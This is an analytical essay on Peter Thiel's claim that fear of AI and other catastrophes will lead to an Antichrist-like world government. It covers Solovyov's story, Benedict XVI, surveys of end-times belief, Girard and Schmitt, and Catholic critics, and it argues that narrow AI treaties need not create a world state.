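The Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov wrote the best-known story about an Antichrist who promises peace. He finished it around the turn of 1900, sensing that he would soon die, according to Ehlen's *W. S. Solowjow* (2025), and he died that summer. The story closes a book of conversations, available in English as Soloviev's *War, Progress, and the End of History* (1915). Solovyov was arguing against Tolstoy, who taught that Christians should not resist evil by force.

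The Antichrist in Solovyov's *A Short Story of Antichrist* (1965), an abridged translation, is a brilliant and self-denying philanthropist of the twenty-first century. He believes in God but loves only himself, and comes to see Christ as his forerunner. When God sends him no sign, he throws himself off a cliff, and a devilish voice rescues him and adopts him as a son. He then writes *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Welfare*, in which readers of every party find what they already wanted. A few pious people notice that the book never mentions Christ's name, but others reply that it hardly needs to because it is so full of Christian love.

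A European assembly elects him president for life and then emperor. In his first manifesto, he announces eternal peace under a single power stronger than all others together. "International law is supported at last by sanctions that have hitherto been lacking", he declares. Within a year he rules the world, and the League of Universal Peace disbands because it is no longer needed. He ends hunger in the second year.

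Christians mostly admire the emperor until a magician joins his court. To win them back, he calls a church council in Jerusalem and offers each confession what he thinks it values most. Catholics get their pope back in Rome, the Orthodox a museum of Christian antiquities, and Protestants a well-funded institute for biblical research. Most of the delegates accept. Elder John, who leads the remaining Orthodox, answers that Christians value Christ himself above everything and asks the emperor to confess him. When the emperor cannot, John cries out that he is the Antichrist, and lightning strikes John dead. Pope Peter II excommunicates the emperor and dies the same way. The few who refused follow a Protestant professor into the desert, where the two dead men revive and the churches unite.

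Opponents of world authority can fairly cite the manifesto of Solovyov's Antichrist, who wants almost the same thing as Pope Francis did, which is for international agreements to have the sanctions they lacked. But Elder John tells the Antichrist, who rules as emperor, that Christians will accept every blessing from him if he confesses Christ. Elder John objects to a man taking Christ's place and saying of his all-conquering power that it "belongs to me". He has no objection to the peace, the bread or the sanctions. A treaty does not belong to anyone in that way, at least while its members can leave.

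John's question would also be a poor test for institutions. An international inspector might well decline to confess Christ, but so might a government minister in any secular country, and few Christians conclude that national governments serve the Antichrist.

Solovyov had himself hoped for universal peace and a reconciliation of faith and science. His emperor shares so many of his ambitions that the story is probably in part self-criticism. Treaty campaigners could learn from it that people who are sure they are saving the world may stop asking whether they are also serving their own egos, and that their admirers may stop asking too.

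### Thiel and Wolfe on Benedict XVI

In July 2026 Peter Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things. They use Solovyov's story to interpret Benedict XVI, and claim that he believed he was living in the end times but only hinted at it for most of his life.

Thiel and Wolfe start with Benedict's study of the medieval theologian Bonaventure, written in the 1950s when he was still Joseph Ratzinger. Bonaventure accepted that nobody can know the day of Christ's return but still looked for signs of it, whereas Thomas Aquinas thought nobody could determine even the period. Thiel and Wolfe think Ratzinger sided with Bonaventure. They also cite his later remarks. In 1988 he opened a lecture in New York by recalling that Solovyov's Antichrist had a theology doctorate from the University of Tübingen. In 2007, as pope, he invited Cardinal Giacomo Biffi to preach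 to Vatican officials, and praised him after Biffi spoke about Solovyov's story. Later that year he quoted Immanuel Kant on a brief reign of the Antichrist.

Benedict was more direct after he resigned. He wrote to a Slovak politician in 2015 that "we see how the power of the Antichrist is expanding". In 2018 he told his biographer, Peter Seewald, that modern society was formulating an anti-Christian creed and that people who opposed it suffered "social excommunication". He said it was natural to fear this "spiritual power of Antichrist".

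These two statements are the best evidence in the essay, and they make it hard to argue that Benedict saw the Antichrist as only a figure of speech. They do not establish that he thought the end was near, since the writer of 1 John also saw antichrists at work in his own day, nineteen centuries ago. Benedict's examples in the interview were same-sex marriage, abortion and the production of human beings in laboratories. None of these is a plan for world peace, and in the last he was objecting that people use technology with too little restraint.

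### Küng's global ethic

Thiel and Wolfe next ask whom Benedict suspected of being the Antichrist. They settle on Hans Küng, the Swiss theologian who taught alongside Benedict at Tübingen, though they also consider Francis and call that theory tempting. John Paul II's Vatican withdrew Küng's licence to teach Catholic theology in 1979.

Küng held that the world's religions already share some basic moral rules and can affirm them together without merging. In 1993 the Parliament of the World's Religions, meeting in Chicago, issued a declaration he had drafted. It includes the Golden Rule and commitments to non-violence, a just economy, truthfulness and equality between men and women. He thought peace between nations required peace between their religions, which in turn required dialogue.

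The German philosopher Robert Spaemann, a friend of Benedict's, attacked this project in a 1996 essay that Thiel and Wolfe quote at length. He mocked Küng for always finding a "reasonable middle path", for example between hedonism and asceticism, and for answering every objection in advance. He also thought Küng had made Christianity too soft, and wrote that Jesus did not expect "a liberated smile" from his listeners when he spoke of the Last Judgment. Thiel and Wolfe compare Küng's approach with the emperor's bestseller, which also reconciled everything.

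Spaemann reasonably objected that if religions matter mainly because they help humanity survive, then believers whose convictions cause friction ought to tone them down, whether or not those convictions are true. Interfaith appeals on AI are open to the same objection when their wording is so general that nobody has to disagree. But this is an objection to a theory of religion, not to AI treaties, because two governments can agree to limit AI without sharing any view about what religions have in common.

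The evidence that Benedict took Küng for the Antichrist is very weak. Solovyov made his joke about Tübingen 28 years before Küng was born, most likely with the university's sceptical biblical scholars in mind, and Benedict had taught there himself. In a 2004 debate with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Benedict, then Cardinal Ratzinger, referred readers to Spaemann's essay. He also made an ordinary academic objection to the global ethic, calling it an abstraction because there is no moral formula that everyone accepts.

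In September 2005, five months after his election, Benedict met Küng for a long, friendly conversation, and the Vatican afterwards praised Küng's work on shared moral values. Even George Weigel, in a very hostile reply in First Things, *An Open Letter to Hans Küng*, recalled that Benedict had been generous to Küng and had encouraged "aspects of your current work". Benedict therefore probably did not believe that Küng was the Antichrist.

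### Peace as a sign of the Antichrist

Thiel and Wolfe treat an obsession with peace as a mark of the Antichrist, and they describe the time before the end as one of "totalitarian peace and safety". Even if the final deceiver will promise peace, such a promise reveals almost nothing about the person making it, because honest diplomats promise peace too and there are far more of them. Jesus promised it as well, and Solovyov's emperor takes his opening line, "My peace I give unto you", from him. A useful sign would be something that honest people rarely do, such as demanding worship or forbidding anyone to leave.

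The essay is also not about AI policy. Thiel and Wolfe mention AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and they never mention treaties or regulation. But Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, credits them with a portrait of an Antichrist who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes" and uses existential risk to justify sweeping powers. He also describes climate activists and AI safety researchers as the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires", who help to build worldwide treaties and AI moratoriums. None of this is in the essay, though some of it resembles what Thiel has said in his lectures, which the article also covers. Fortune states that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the story, but that does not prove that AI caused the confusion.

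### Replies about Benedict

In *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, the church historian Massimo Faggioli (2026) responds mainly to the essay's politics and sees it as the work of "authoritarian technocrats posing as theologians". He also objects that Thiel judges Benedict too timid to announce the end times. He describes the essay accurately here, since Thiel and Wolfe call Benedict's reticence a great error. His claim that Thiel leaves open whether Francis was the Antichrist is less accurate, because the essay names Küng instead, as the Viennese theologian Bernhard Mallmann noticed. Daniel Rober, a scholar of Catholicism, told National Catholic Reporter that Thiel's Antichrist seems to come from mid-century anticommunist rhetoric. Thiel may have found the idea there, but that does not explain what Benedict meant in his 2015 letter.

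In the Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026), Marcello Neri, an Italian professor of ethics, argues that Benedict used the Antichrist to talk about church politics. According to Neri, Benedict feared the end of an era for the Catholic Church and saw the enemy in Catholics who had adopted modern ideas. The 2015 letter fits this reading rather well, because Benedict goes on to pray for strong shepherds who will defend the Church. Neri also claims that Thiel wants to recruit American Catholics for Trump's religious programme, which goes beyond anything in the essay.

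A more sympathetic reply, VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times*, accepts that Benedict thought he was living in the end times but points to church law to explain his silence. Thiel and Wolfe guess instead that he feared for his academic reputation or for his flock's state of mind. In 1516 the Fifth Lateran Council forbade preachers to announce a fixed time for the coming of the Antichrist and called those who had done so liars. The council was following Augustine. A bishop called Hesychius had conceded to Augustine that nobody knew the hour, but thought Christians could tell from events that it was approaching. Augustine replied that they could not know even the approximate date.

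Thiel's position is close to that of Hesychius. In an interview that Astrid published before the essay appeared, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro said that Thiel claims not to care about the day or hour but wants to know whether this is the right week, month or century. Thiel is a Protestant, so the council does not bind him, and he has some Catholic support in the Roman Catechism of 1566, which teaches that Christ described the signs of the end so that people would recognise them. Still, if Benedict's own church had long discouraged such announcements, we need no hidden motive to explain his caution.

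According to Kathpress' *USA-Experte warnt Europa vor neuer Technokraten-Theologie*, Mallmann grants that both men think in apocalyptic terms but objects that they differ in tone and purpose. He says Thiel pictures the end of the world, while Ratzinger speaks of the hope of rescue through judgment. *Spe Salvi*, the encyclical in which Benedict quoted Kant, supports Mallmann's reading. Benedict XVI (2007) begins it with Paul's words about being saved in hope and says that a reliable hope lets people cope with a hard present. He later warns that technical progress without moral progress threatens humanity.

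Thiel and Wolfe also shortened the Kant quotation. The American Conservative prints a fuller version, in which Kant supposes that the Antichrist's regime would rest on "fear and self-interest". Opponents of an AI treaty might welcome the missing words, since campaigners for one appeal to fear of catastrophe. But companies and governments that refuse limits because they fear losing a race also act from fear and self-interest. Kant himself did not distrust plans for peace, and a year after the essay Benedict quoted, he proposed a federation of free states in *Perpetual Peace*.

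Benedict's call in *Caritas in Veritate* for a world political authority, whose tasks would include disarmament, is even harder to reconcile with an Antichrist who promises peace. Thiel and Wolfe do not mention this call, but they find it significant that in April 2009, two months before signing the document, Benedict laid his pallium, a woollen band that marks his office, on the tomb of Celestine V. Celestine was a medieval pope who resigned, and some people thought his successor was the Antichrist. Benedict was visiting L'Aquila, where an earthquake had just damaged the church that holds the tomb.

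Nothing Benedict wrote could disprove the theory if his plainest requests may be a disguise while his gestures and jokes count as evidence. Someone who answers that he concealed his real opinion even there runs into this problem.

### End-times belief and policy

The Pew Research Center surveyed about 10,000 American adults in April 2022 and found that 39 percent thought humanity was living in the end times. The share was 63 percent among evangelical Protestants, 76 percent among members of historically Black Protestant churches and 27 percent among Catholics. Only 10 percent of all adults thought Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Pew did not ask whether respondents expected a world government.

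In an earlier survey, taken after Hurricane Sandy, the Public Religion Research Institute found that 65 percent of white evangelicals saw the severity of recent natural disasters as evidence of the end times, according to Nature World News (2013). Robin Veldman's book *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* cites a 2011 survey in which 67 percent of white evangelicals said this and 52 percent saw the disasters as evidence of climate change. Those figures add up to 119 percent, so at least 19 percent must have believed both.

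In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* (2013), the American political scientists Barker and Bearce tested whether such beliefs affect support for policy. They reasoned that people who expect history to end have less reason to pay for benefits in the distant future. They compared the attitudes of Americans who believe in the Second Coming, Christ's return to earth, with those of other Americans, and checked the idea against opinions on other policies. The Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large national survey project, lists a conference version, Barker and Bearce's *End Times Theology, The Shadow of the Future, and American Exceptionalism* (2011), among its publications.

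Barker and Bearce found that belief in the Second Coming reduced the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act on climate change "by more than 12 percent", as quoted in Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*. In their sample, 76 percent of Republicans held the belief in 2006, the Society of Environmental Journalists (2013) reported. Barker and Bearce concluded that climate legislation would meet stiff resistance even if every Democrat wanted it, and that American institutions such as the Senate filibuster often let a minority block what most voters want. A treaty is even easier to block, because 34 of the 100 senators can defeat one.

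A 12 percent effect is noticeable but not overwhelming, and such a survey cannot prove that the belief caused the attitude. The measure is also very broad. Christians profess in the Nicene Creed that Christ will come again, so the believers in the study could include Catholics who agree with the popes on climate treaties as well as readers of *Left Behind*. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* called the conclusion absurd. That dismisses a measured difference too readily, but the writer was right to resist the idea that hope for Christ's return makes people indifferent to later generations. Veldman, who did fieldwork among evangelicals, puts more weight on their social world and on Christian Right leaders who taught them that doubt about climate change was the biblical view.

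No published survey seems to have asked the same people about the end times and about an AI treaty, so nobody knows whether a similar effect exists. The climate result is a poor guide because Barker and Bearce studied indifference to the distant future, and people who dread a world government are not indifferent. Campaigners for a halt treaty also fear a disaster within years or decades, which should worry even someone who expects Christ to return fairly soon. A person who thinks AI might help to impose the mark of the beast could want strict limits on it and still refuse to let an international body enforce them.

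## Peter Thiel's argument that AI regulation leads to a world state

Peter Thiel argues that people frightened of technology will accept a world government to keep them safe, and that this government would be the reign of the Antichrist. He was the first outside investor in Facebook and co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces, armies and intelligence agencies. He grew up Lutheran, and in 2025 he described himself to an audience as a "small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal".

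Thiel has been making the argument since 2023, mostly in talks and interviews. He explained it at length to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, in October 2024, and discussed it with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, in June 2025. He gave four lectures on it in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The organisers asked the audience to keep the lectures off the record, but journalists obtained recordings, and The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quote from them. In November 2025 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published a literary version of the argument, *Voyages to the End of the World*, in First Things.

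### The argument in six steps

Thiel tends to digress, but the parts of the argument hardly change from one version to the next:

1. New technology could destroy us. In Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*, recorded in February 2024, Thiel told the economist Tyler Cowen that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously".
2. Fear of such a disaster gives power to anyone who promises safety. "If you're scared enough of these things, that's the weapon," he said in the Hoover interview.
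3. Only worldwide enforcement could remove the danger. He told Douthat that "one-world governance" is the default political solution to existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, he told Hoover, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
4. Nobody could check such a government or escape from it. "There would be no outside left."
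5. Halting technology would also make politics nastier. If the economy stops growing, people can gain only at one another's expense, and Thiel expects such a society to become "much more autocratic, much more totalitarian".
6. The Bible warned Christians about this ruler. Thiel takes "peace and safety" in 1 Thessalonians 5:3 to be the Antichrist's slogan, and thinks it is far more persuasive now than it would have been in 1750, because the alternative is "the destruction of all things".

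Thiel concludes that people should fear both disaster and world government, but should be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it".

Thiel partly got the idea from a gap he noticed in the plots of two stories, Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist and Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World* (1907). He complains that in both, the Antichrist takes over the world with hypnotic speeches and nobody has a good reason to submit. He thinks Solovyov and Benson could not have supplied a reason, because people in 1900 could not imagine weapons that might end the world. People have been able to imagine such weapons since 1945, and Thiel likes to cite *One World or None*, a 1946 film whose narrator calls worldwide control of atomic energy a matter of life or death.

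In "Voyages", Thiel and Wolfe follow the theme through Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, *Gulliver's Travels*, the comic *Watchmen* and the Japanese manga *One Piece*. *Watchmen* is the most relevant to AI. Its villain, a billionaire pacifist, fakes an alien attack that kills millions in New York, and the Americans and Soviets form a world government to defend the planet. In *One Piece*, a World Government has ruled for eight centuries and suppresses an older, better technology. Thiel and Wolfe then replace the film's question with "Antichrist or Armageddon?", because a choice between two evils makes a Christian look for a third way. But the only third way they offer is a prayer for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities", which doesn't help a government decide what to do about a dangerous laboratory.

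### What Thiel takes from René Girard

Thiel got to know René Girard, a French Catholic thinker, at Stanford and calls himself a "hardcore Girardian". *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic column by the economist Jerry Bowyer in the evangelical magazine WORLD, explains Girard's theory clearly. People learn what to want by copying one another, so they come to want the same things and become rivals. When the rivalry threatens to tear a community apart, everyone turns on one victim, whose death or expulsion restores the peace. Ancient myths presented the victim as guilty, whereas the Gospels present Jesus as innocent. Once people have learned to sympathise with victims, killing them no longer unites a community. Girard concluded that humanity was losing its oldest means of containing violence just as it was acquiring nuclear weapons.

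Girard's ideas are the source of Thiel's belief that human violence, rather than an act of God, will bring about the apocalypse. They also explain his distrust of unanimity. He told the Hoover Institution that a world state would be "the largest crowd" and that the Bible teaches the "madness of crowds". Girard also described an Antichrist who boasts of delivering the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised. Thiel accordingly expects the Antichrist to be a great humanitarian, perhaps an "effective altruist". Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many work on the risks of AI.

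Girard's theory fits a panic better than it fits a treaty negotiation. A crowd, in his sense, unites quickly against a single victim. Diplomats negotiating a treaty represent rival governments and may spend years arguing over an inspection clause, so they do not behave much like such a crowd.

### Carl Schmitt and the restrainer

Thiel's other main source is Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt thought politics depends on dividing people into friends and enemies. He doubted humanity could ever unite politically, "because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet". Thiel and Wolfe quote this remark when discussing *Watchmen*, whose villain invents an enemy to unite humanity.

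Schmitt equated a world state with the reign of the Antichrist, so he looked for the katechon, Paul's unnamed restrainer. Paul mentions it in only two verses, which leaves its identity open to interpretation. According to Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, Schmitt's candidates included the Roman Empire, the medieval German emperors and the Third Reich, and Patriarch Kirill of Moscow has since added the Russian Federation. Thiel's candidate for 1949 to 1989 is anti-communism. He told Cowen that it was "pretty violent, pretty hard to morally justify, not really that Christian", but that it worked.

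The idea is dangerous because, if a world state is the worst thing that could happen, a government that claims to be preventing one can ask people to overlook nearly anything else it does. Thiel partly sees this. He told Cowen not to put much weight on the katechon, and he has handed out T-shirts with the slogan "Don't Immanentize the Katechon", a joking warning against identifying the katechon with any actual government or leader.

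He probably learned that caution from Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian and lifelong peace activist. Bullard reports in Wired's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* that Thiel heard Palaver lecture on Schmitt at Stanford in 1996 and rushed to introduce himself. Palaver argued that Schmitt feared a unified world so much that he mistook Hitler for the restrainer. The Nazis' crimes then led other countries to found the United Nations, the kind of global institution Schmitt had dreaded. Palaver meant to discredit Schmitt's theory and has been dismayed to find that he helped spread it.

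Thiel acknowledged to Cowen that "there's always a risk that the katechon becomes the Antichrist," and added that after 1989 the anti-communists set out to govern the world instead of going home. He told the San Francisco audience that the United States is the natural candidate for both roles. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who admires the lectures, agrees in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that America could turn into the thing it restrains, and calls this one of Thiel's "deepest and most unsettling points."

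This admission seriously weakens the case against an AI treaty. If the United States refused every agreement to prevent a world state and then built the first superintelligence, it could itself become the power it meant to restrain. Douglas Farrow, a Catholic theologian in Montreal, makes a similar point about surveillance in *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026). He writes that Thiel apparently wants America to restrain China even if America becomes more like China in the process, provided that entrepreneurs stay free.

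Palaver rejects the search for a political restrainer. *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (Palaver, 2025) traces the idea to archaic religion rather than Christianity. In a companion article, he argues that Girard thought a new union of church and state would be very dangerous and that sincere Christian faith and practice could restrain evil well enough. When Thiel told a Paris audience in 2023 that Girard gave no practical advice, Palaver stood up and corrected him, saying that Girard used to tell young people to go to church. Thiel has repeated the advice ever since. He also told Hoover that although Mother Teresa was a greater saint than the emperor Constantine, part of him prefers Constantine's Christianity. Palaver's position is closer to Girard's than Thiel's is, but it leaves governments with little to do, and somebody still has to decide what happens when a company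 is about to release a system that could help terrorists make a virus.

### Whether fear leads to world government

Good evidence supports the second step of the argument, at least within countries. *Reason* compares Thiel's warning with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew with each war and depression and never shrank all the way back. Thiel's own example is the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks. He told Cowen that he might once have expected chaotic terrorism all over the world, but people instead got the Patriot Act and close monitoring of their money.

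In his San Francisco lectures, Thiel extended the example abroad, naming "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of an "Antichrist-like system" and complaining that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". He connected this with the mark of the beast in Revelation 13, without which nobody can buy or sell. Sanctions can ruin innocent people, and it is hard to live without a bank account. But national governments built this system, mostly under American leadership, and they use it against one another. The system is better evidence that a powerful state can extend its reach through banks than that a single world government is forming.

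Cowen objected that collapse into disorder seems more likely than world government. He found it hard to imagine China taking over India, or any one power ruling much of the Middle East. The record since 1945 mostly supports him. If fear of annihilation were enough to produce a world state, the atomic bomb should have produced one. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb's development, said there could be no permanent peace without world government. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. *One World or None* presented world government and nuclear war as the only alternatives, and neither has happened.

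Thiel and Wolfe present John F. Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963 as a revival of the one-world idea, because he hoped for an international system that could settle disputes and allow disarmament. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground but created no new authority. During the Covid pandemic, frightened governments closed their borders and restricted exports of masks and vaccines. When members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, they specified that the organisation cannot order a country to impose a lockdown.

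Eighty years is a short record, and a single world government created out of fear would prove Thiel right. A superintelligence that no government could control might also frighten all governments at once, which the atomic bomb did not do. So far, though, fears of catastrophe have led to larger national governments and some narrow treaties rather than a world state.

### Whether safety would need a world state

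The argument is weakest where it moves from worldwide enforcement to a world state, because governments can enforce a rule together and remain separate. The Paris climate agreement is a fair test, since Thiel often uses the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg as his example. Each country sets its own target under that agreement, and the United States has left it twice.

Thiel could answer that nobody who feared extinction would settle for such a weak treaty. On this view, a treaty is either too loose to remove the danger or so strict that it becomes dangerous itself, and frightened people will keep demanding stricter rules. This is a better argument than the one he usually gives, but it needs evidence that treaties tend to grow into governments, and the nuclear agreements have been lapsing instead.

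Thiel's picture of what enforcement requires comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom imagined a technology so cheap and destructive that any small group could use it to devastate civilisation. He concluded that people in such a world would be safe only under extremely effective policing and global governance. His claim is conditional, and he warned that the same powers could lead to lasting tyranny, but Thiel treats the claim as a programme.

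Monitoring "every keystroke" would be necessary only if someone could build a catastrophic AI on an ordinary computer. Today the most capable systems need data centres full of specialised chips that very few companies can make, so an inspector could count chips without reading anyone's messages. If researchers learn to build such systems with much less hardware, Thiel's description will become more accurate. The disagreement is therefore largely about a technical forecast that the Bible does not address.

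The Hoover interviewer, Peter Robinson, also raised the Catholic reply that subsidiarity would keep a larger government in check. Thiel said that subsidiarity was good but that "too much of the power has to be at the top level". He argued that people who treat climate change or nuclear weapons as absolute priorities will not leave the decision to the city of Palo Alto. He has a point about climate change, because nearly everything people do releases some carbon, so a body with unlimited authority over emissions could regulate almost anything. A ban on building superintelligence is much narrower. It would concern a few companies and leave cities in charge of local matters such as schools, policing and parking.

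In the Douthat interview, Thiel gave a subtler example of how global control might arrive. Many countries defer to the American drug regulator, and a company with a new reactor design would struggle to build it in Argentina if the American nuclear regulator had not approved it. So rules can spread without a treaty, though this control has limits, since Russia and China build reactors without American approval. But the example counts against refusing a treaty, because Argentina has no vote in an American agency but could at least bargain over an international agreement and decline to sign it.

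Thiel does not reject all treaties. He told Hoover that countries should perhaps have trade treaties, but that these "should always be negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade", because believers neglect the details. Governments would do well to apply this advice to an AI treaty. They could send negotiators who distrust international bodies to hold out for narrow powers and an exit clause. Ronald Reagan, whose anti-communist coalition shaped Thiel's politics as a teenager, negotiated with the Soviet Union with roughly this kind of distrust.

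The claim about stagnation also depends on how much a treaty would forbid. *EA as Antichrist*, a neutral summary on a forum for effective altruists, lists as one of Thiel's premises that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. If that premise is false, economies could still grow by other means during a halt to superintelligence, including by using the AI systems people already have. Even if it is true, a treaty could allow AI for medicine or materials. Jay Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, says that some caution about technology is simply prudence, one of the four cardinal virtues. That is true, but prudence can also count against delay, for instance if a new drug would save lives.

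### What survives without the prophecy

Someone who isn't religious can accept the fourth step, that a government with "no outside left" would be uniquely dangerous. It is a secular form of the argument from human sin, and Thiel supports it with Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, rather than the Bible. He also wonders how high taxes would go if nobody could move to Texas, and compares the result to East Germany "with no escape".

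Thiel fears this tyranny but, unlike secular writers who fear a permanent world dictatorship, does not expect it to last forever. He told Hoover that the one-world state "doesn't quite work" and that Armageddon follows anyway, perhaps because "the AI still goes mad". In his Paris lecture he predicted that the regime would end in an explosion of violence after decades of pent-up energy.

The prophecy adds very little to this argument. A Christian who expects a final tyrant can tell whether a particular treaty would help that tyrant only by asking what powers it grants and who could withdraw them. The biblical support is also thin, since Paul does not attribute "peace and safety" to the Antichrist. According to Reason, Thiel cites Matthew 24:6 to show that the Antichrist will talk constantly about Armageddon. In that verse, Jesus tells his disciples that they will hear of wars and should not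 be alarmed, but he does not mention a ruler who spreads alarm.

Farrow says Paul or John would not have thought "Antichrist or Armageddon?" a sensible question. He argues that the only biblical answer is "both", because "Armageddon is Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate". This is a strong reply to the 2025 essay, in which Thiel and Wolfe hope to avoid both. It is less effective against the Hoover interview, where Thiel says the Antichrist comes first and disaster afterwards. Farrow also asks why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Jesus. He argues that "deploying Christian symbols to express a thought does not make the thought Christian", and that the lust for power is what needs restraining, in entrepreneurs too.

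### The "legionnaires" of the Antichrist

In the San Francisco lectures, Thiel said that an Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been an evil scientist like Dr. Strangelove, but that today's is "a luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Thunberg, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence, "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Thiel argues that people who spread fear of catastrophe serve the Antichrist, whatever they intend, by preparing the public to accept his tyranny.

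The description fits Thunberg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky badly. Thunberg constantly tells politicians to listen to scientists. Bostrom helped found a movement to improve human beings through technology. Yudkowsky wants to stop one line of research but is enthusiastic about many others, and Thiel once donated to his institute. Yudkowsky is still the best example for Thiel's purposes, because he wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that defied an international agreement. Such an agreement would need force behind it, so it is fair to ask who would command the bombers, even though Yudkowsky was asking for a pact between states and not a world government.

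Girard's followers have a particular reason to object, since he taught them to be suspicious whenever a community blames its troubles on a few people. Bullard met many of them at a conference in Rome in 2025 and found that they wanted less scapegoating and had no interest in building restrainers. *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic*, a sympathetic essay in First Things, instead uses Girard's ideas against the campaigners, suggesting that calls to halt AI mask "deeper spiritual anxieties" and that envy motivates the demand for a world state. Some campaigners may be envious, but that would not show whether the systems they worry about are safe.

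The most important objection to the label came from *Avvenire*, the newspaper of the Italian bishops' conference, which complained that Thiel's description of the Antichrist applies to "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*). If warning of danger is a sign of the Antichrist's cause, every safety official shows it. If kindness and philanthropy are also signs, good conduct cannot clear anyone, and neither can opposing the Antichrist, since the restrainer may turn into him. Because no behaviour could refute the charge, it cannot help distinguish a dangerous regulator from a harmless one.

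*Avvenire* goes slightly too far, because Thiel accepts some treaties and says that good works go wrong "when they get overly combined with state power", by which he means when a government compels them. That gives him the beginnings of a test, but he has not applied it to the people he names, and he told Cowen that his was "not a very empirical argument". The label also fits Thiel rather well, since he has spent three years travelling the world to warn audiences of a catastrophe, and he has said himself that someone who talks too much about Armageddon may be "secretly pushing the agenda of the Antichrist".

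### The lectures in Innsbruck and Rome

Theologians had an early chance to answer Thiel in August 2025, when Palaver hosted a closed rehearsal of the San Francisco lectures at the University of Innsbruck. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern* quotes a report in the Austrian magazine Falter that about twenty theologians were invited to four sessions, each scheduled to last four hours. Palaver said he agreed to the event because he hoped Thiel would reconsider. Thiel gave the lectures in San Francisco the following month.

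Thiel gave another series in Rome from 15 to 18 March 2026, to an invited audience. Early reports placed it at the Angelicum, the Dominican university where the future Leo XIV wrote his doctoral thesis, but the Angelicum said it was neither organising nor hosting the event (Winfield, 2026). The announced organisers were the Cluny Institute at the Catholic University of America and an Italian cultural association named after the priest and philosopher Vincenzo Gioberti. The American university said it was not a sponsor and that Cluny was an independent initiative. Italian members of parliament called Thiel's ideas "scandalous" and asked for more openness about their government's dealings with Palantir.

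Several Catholic writers criticised Thiel that week. In an essay published the day before the lectures began, Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who advised Pope Francis on AI, described him as a political theologian at the heart of Silicon Valley who radicalises Western ideas of individuality, progress and competition. He also called Thiel's work "a sustained act of heresy against the liberal consensus". First Things reported that Benanti had branded Thiel a heretic, but the liberal consensus is political, and a Christian may dissent from it without denying any doctrine. Benanti's phrase fairly describes a man who says liberalism is exhausted, but it does not refute the claim that a world state would be dangerous, which most liberals would accept.

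The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro thinks one should begin with Thiel's "slippage, from capital to sacred text" (Spadaro (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Rome*). In an interview that Astrid published, he said that theologians handle the katechon and the Antichrist with caution, whereas Thiel uses them like two entry tickets to a start-up. The comparison is unkind, but two obscure verses are a poor basis for AI policy. *Avvenire*'s claim that Thiel "does not believe humanity can be redeemed" is harder to defend, because Thiel told Hoover that "God will work it all out", however badly people choose.

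Benanti, Spadaro and *Avvenire* were giving their own opinions, and none of them can issue church teaching. The two universities denied involvement without judging Thiel's argument. The events in Rome show that prominent Catholics wanted to keep their distance from him, but a Catholic who agrees with him about world government has not broken any rule.

### Objections based on Thiel's investments

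The most common reply to Thiel is that he owns part of a surveillance company. Douthat asked him whether he might be building the Antichrist's tools, and after some hesitation Thiel answered, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." Thiel also invests in AI and would probably lose money under strict rules. These interests are good reasons to check his claims carefully, but they do not show that any of the six steps in his argument is false.

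Lonsdale makes the same mistake in Thiel's favour. He asks readers to keep an open mind because Thiel backed Facebook, SpaceX and JD Vance before other people saw their promise, but being good at picking companies doesn't qualify someone to interpret Paul. Lonsdale also openly says that he co-founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost twenty-five years, so his praise is not independent.

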